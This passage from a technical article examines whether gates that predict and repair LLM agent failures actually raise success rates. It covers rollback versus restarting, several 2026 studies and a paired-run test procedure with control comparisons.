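Repeating the runs helps less than it seems to. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 ungated attempts, of which 16 succeeded and 134 failed. The gate would then have disrupted 9 of the successes and recovered 16 of the failures. If the gate made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time. At these rates, a developer would need about 600 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.7 points. For an agent that usually succeeds, the recovery rate is less certain than the disruption rate because there are few failures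 to recover.

The full run of 202 tasks is the better test. In that run, the ungated agent succeeded only 5.8% of the time, about half as often as in the pilot. At that success rate, the pilot's recovery and disruption rates implied a gain of about 8 points. The two rollback versions did improve on the ungated agent, but only by 1.1 and 2.1 points, far less than the pilot's rates implied.

Rates can also change with the mix of tasks. In Reitich's experiments with arithmetic problems, rates averaged over all difficulty levels predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same. When a new set of problems had only one difficulty level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

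The combined rates that Vasudev and colleagues give for HotpotQA and GAIA are not safe to reuse. Their appendix lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, which would be a clear gain, but Qwen's success rate fell in every gated version on both datasets. The formula holds exactly for paired runs, so those counts can't come from the runs in the main results.

### How much perfect prediction could add

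A gate that fired only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail would disrupt no successful runs, but it would recover only the tasks that its repair can fix. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper limit for rollback on HotpotQA and compared it with running each task twice and always choosing the better result.

| Agent | Without the gate | Rollback with perfect prediction | Perfect choice between two runs |
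|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction adds 4 to 8 points, and perfect choice adds 7 to 11. The paper's text gives 11 to 17 points for perfect choice, which does not match its table. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that when disruptions are more common than recoveries, choosing between finished runs is better than intervening.

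The comparison is better evidence about rollback than about prediction. A gate that correctly predicted every failure and restarted those attempts from scratch would succeed whenever either the first or the second attempt succeeded, which is the same result as a perfect choice between two runs. The gap in the table therefore suggests that undoing one action works less well than restarting when an attempt is going to fail.

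Neither limit is achievable in practice. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between two runs with different outcomes, the choice was correct on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Choosing between finished runs also requires two full attempts at every task.

### Stronger critics, stronger agents and more targeted repairs

Vasudev and colleagues did not test a leading general-purpose model as the critic, so it remains unknown whether a much stronger critic would help. They did train critics with 14 billion parameters, but the best had an AUROC of 0.93, slightly below the small critic's. They attribute this to the training data, which came from only two sets of tasks.

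The agents were three models in one software framework, and most of the tasks were short. The only coding test had models write a patch in a single attempt, so it does not cover agents that work on a codebase for hours.

Stronger agents may need less help because they correct more of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by computer-use and web agents and found that the agents recovered from 725 on their own. The median recovery took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks. On shared tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors, compared with 44% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An alarm can therefore correctly flag an error that the agent would have fixed anyway, and this probably happens more often as agents improve.

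The two repairs in the study were also deliberately crude. Replacing the standard warning with a written explanation raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it scored without the gate. The same change lowered MiniMax's score from 36.7% to 24.7%. But several later systems with more specific repairs report clear gains.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used programmed checks that recompute an agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that it made every required call. In one test, the checks raised no alarm on any of 63 sound runs. The repair returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and reran it from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for sampling again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. With almost no disruptions, the formula gives nearly the same gain, because recovering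 45% of the 48% of runs that failed adds about 22 points.

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model diagnose a stalled or poorly grounded agent and retrieve advice that had worked on similar failures. At 200 points where the gate fired, they continued one copy of the agent with the advice and one without it. The copy with advice scored higher in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101. On a shopping benchmark, the full system scored 0.468 and the unassisted agent scored 0.170. When they gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not the agent needed it, the score was only 0.136.

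A gate can also be trained on such paired runs to predict whether a repair will help. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a household agent outdated or missing observations, then compared how it did when it continued and when it requested a fresh observation. They trained a separate predictor of success for each option and a detector for faulty observations. The resulting gate raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, or nine more successes in 300 episodes, and never requested a fresh observation when the existing ones were correct.

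*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that live guidance also helped coding agents, with gains of 5 to 15 points on two sets of software tasks. The smallest gains, about 5 points, were for MiniMax-M2.5, a newer version of the model that lost the most in Vasudev and colleagues' tests.

Better error detection alone may not be enough when the model lacks the facts to make a correction. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found that flagging a wrong claim without supplying the correct value did not improve accuracy. Revising with poor information can even be worse than not revising. In *ExecCritic* (2026), coding agents revised finished solutions using tests written by another model. One agent's success rate was 61.2% without revision, 64.1% with tests from a trained model, and 57.3% with tests from the untrained version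 of that model.

### Running the test

The following procedure measures the effect of the whole gated system, including its repairs:

1. Fix the agent, signal, threshold, repair and scoring rule in advance. Choose tasks that resemble those in real use and had no part in setting the threshold.
2. Run every task with and without the gate, several times each. Where possible, also save the agent's state when the gate first fires, then continue some copies with the repair and some without it.
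3. Record both outcomes, the step at which the gate first fired, the number of times it fired, and all tokens, including those of the verifier and any retries.
4. Count recoveries and disruptions, and calculate the change in success with a confidence interval. Do this separately for easy and hard tasks.
5. Run the control comparisons in the table below.
6. Use the gate only if the gain is larger than its uncertainty and worth its cost. Repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, tools or mix of tasks.

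Saved states should be checked separately, because a run restored from one may differ from the original for technical reasons. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, first confirms that a restored run reproduces the original when randomness is switched off. It then runs 4 continuations for each option, and 16 when the decision is close.

Vasudev and colleagues' figures imply that even without the gate, about 8 to 22 of 100 HotpotQA tasks change outcome between two runs of Qwen, depending on which of their tables one uses. Chance alone would therefore produce 4 to 11 apparent disruptions and as many apparent recoveries. One of their gated runs had 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, which is hard to distinguish from chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that ten runs per agent can reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, but that detecting a one-point difference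 typically takes 36.

Developers should separately count answers that the scoring program can't read. In their study of self-revision, Chen and colleagues found that where many first answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. A second attempt that only puts the same answer in the expected format can therefore look like better reasoning.

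| Comparison | How to run it | Sign that the gate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | The same tasks with and without the gate | Disruptions equal or outnumber recoveries |
| Ungated control | A second set of ungated runs | Failed tasks succeed as often on a second ungated run as with the gate |
| Random gate | Fires as often as the real gate, at similar steps, but ignores the score | It does as well as the real gate, so the signal adds nothing |
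| Length-only gate | Fires on the number of steps or tokens, with its own tuned threshold | It does as well, so the score may only be measuring length |
| Plain retry | Fires when the real gate does, but samples again without a diagnosis | It recovers as many tasks, so the diagnosis adds nothing |
| Equal token budget | The ungated agent spends the same total on extra attempts, and the system chooses among them by a vote or an available check | It solves as many tasks for the same cost |

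Comparison with the random gate can also show that a signal is useful. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) tested a gate that uses confidence to decide which questions need a search for more information. It had an average answer score of 0.483, compared with 0.459 when the same number of questions were chosen at random, and it did better in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Comparison with the length-only gate matters because trace length accounted for most of the apparent signal in Mallappa's audit of token confidence.

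The equal-budget comparison is easy to leave out. Ji and colleagues' system used 1.54 times as many tokens as the unassisted agent, and a rival monitor used 2.44 times as many, but their main results do not show how well the unassisted agent would have done with those extra tokens.
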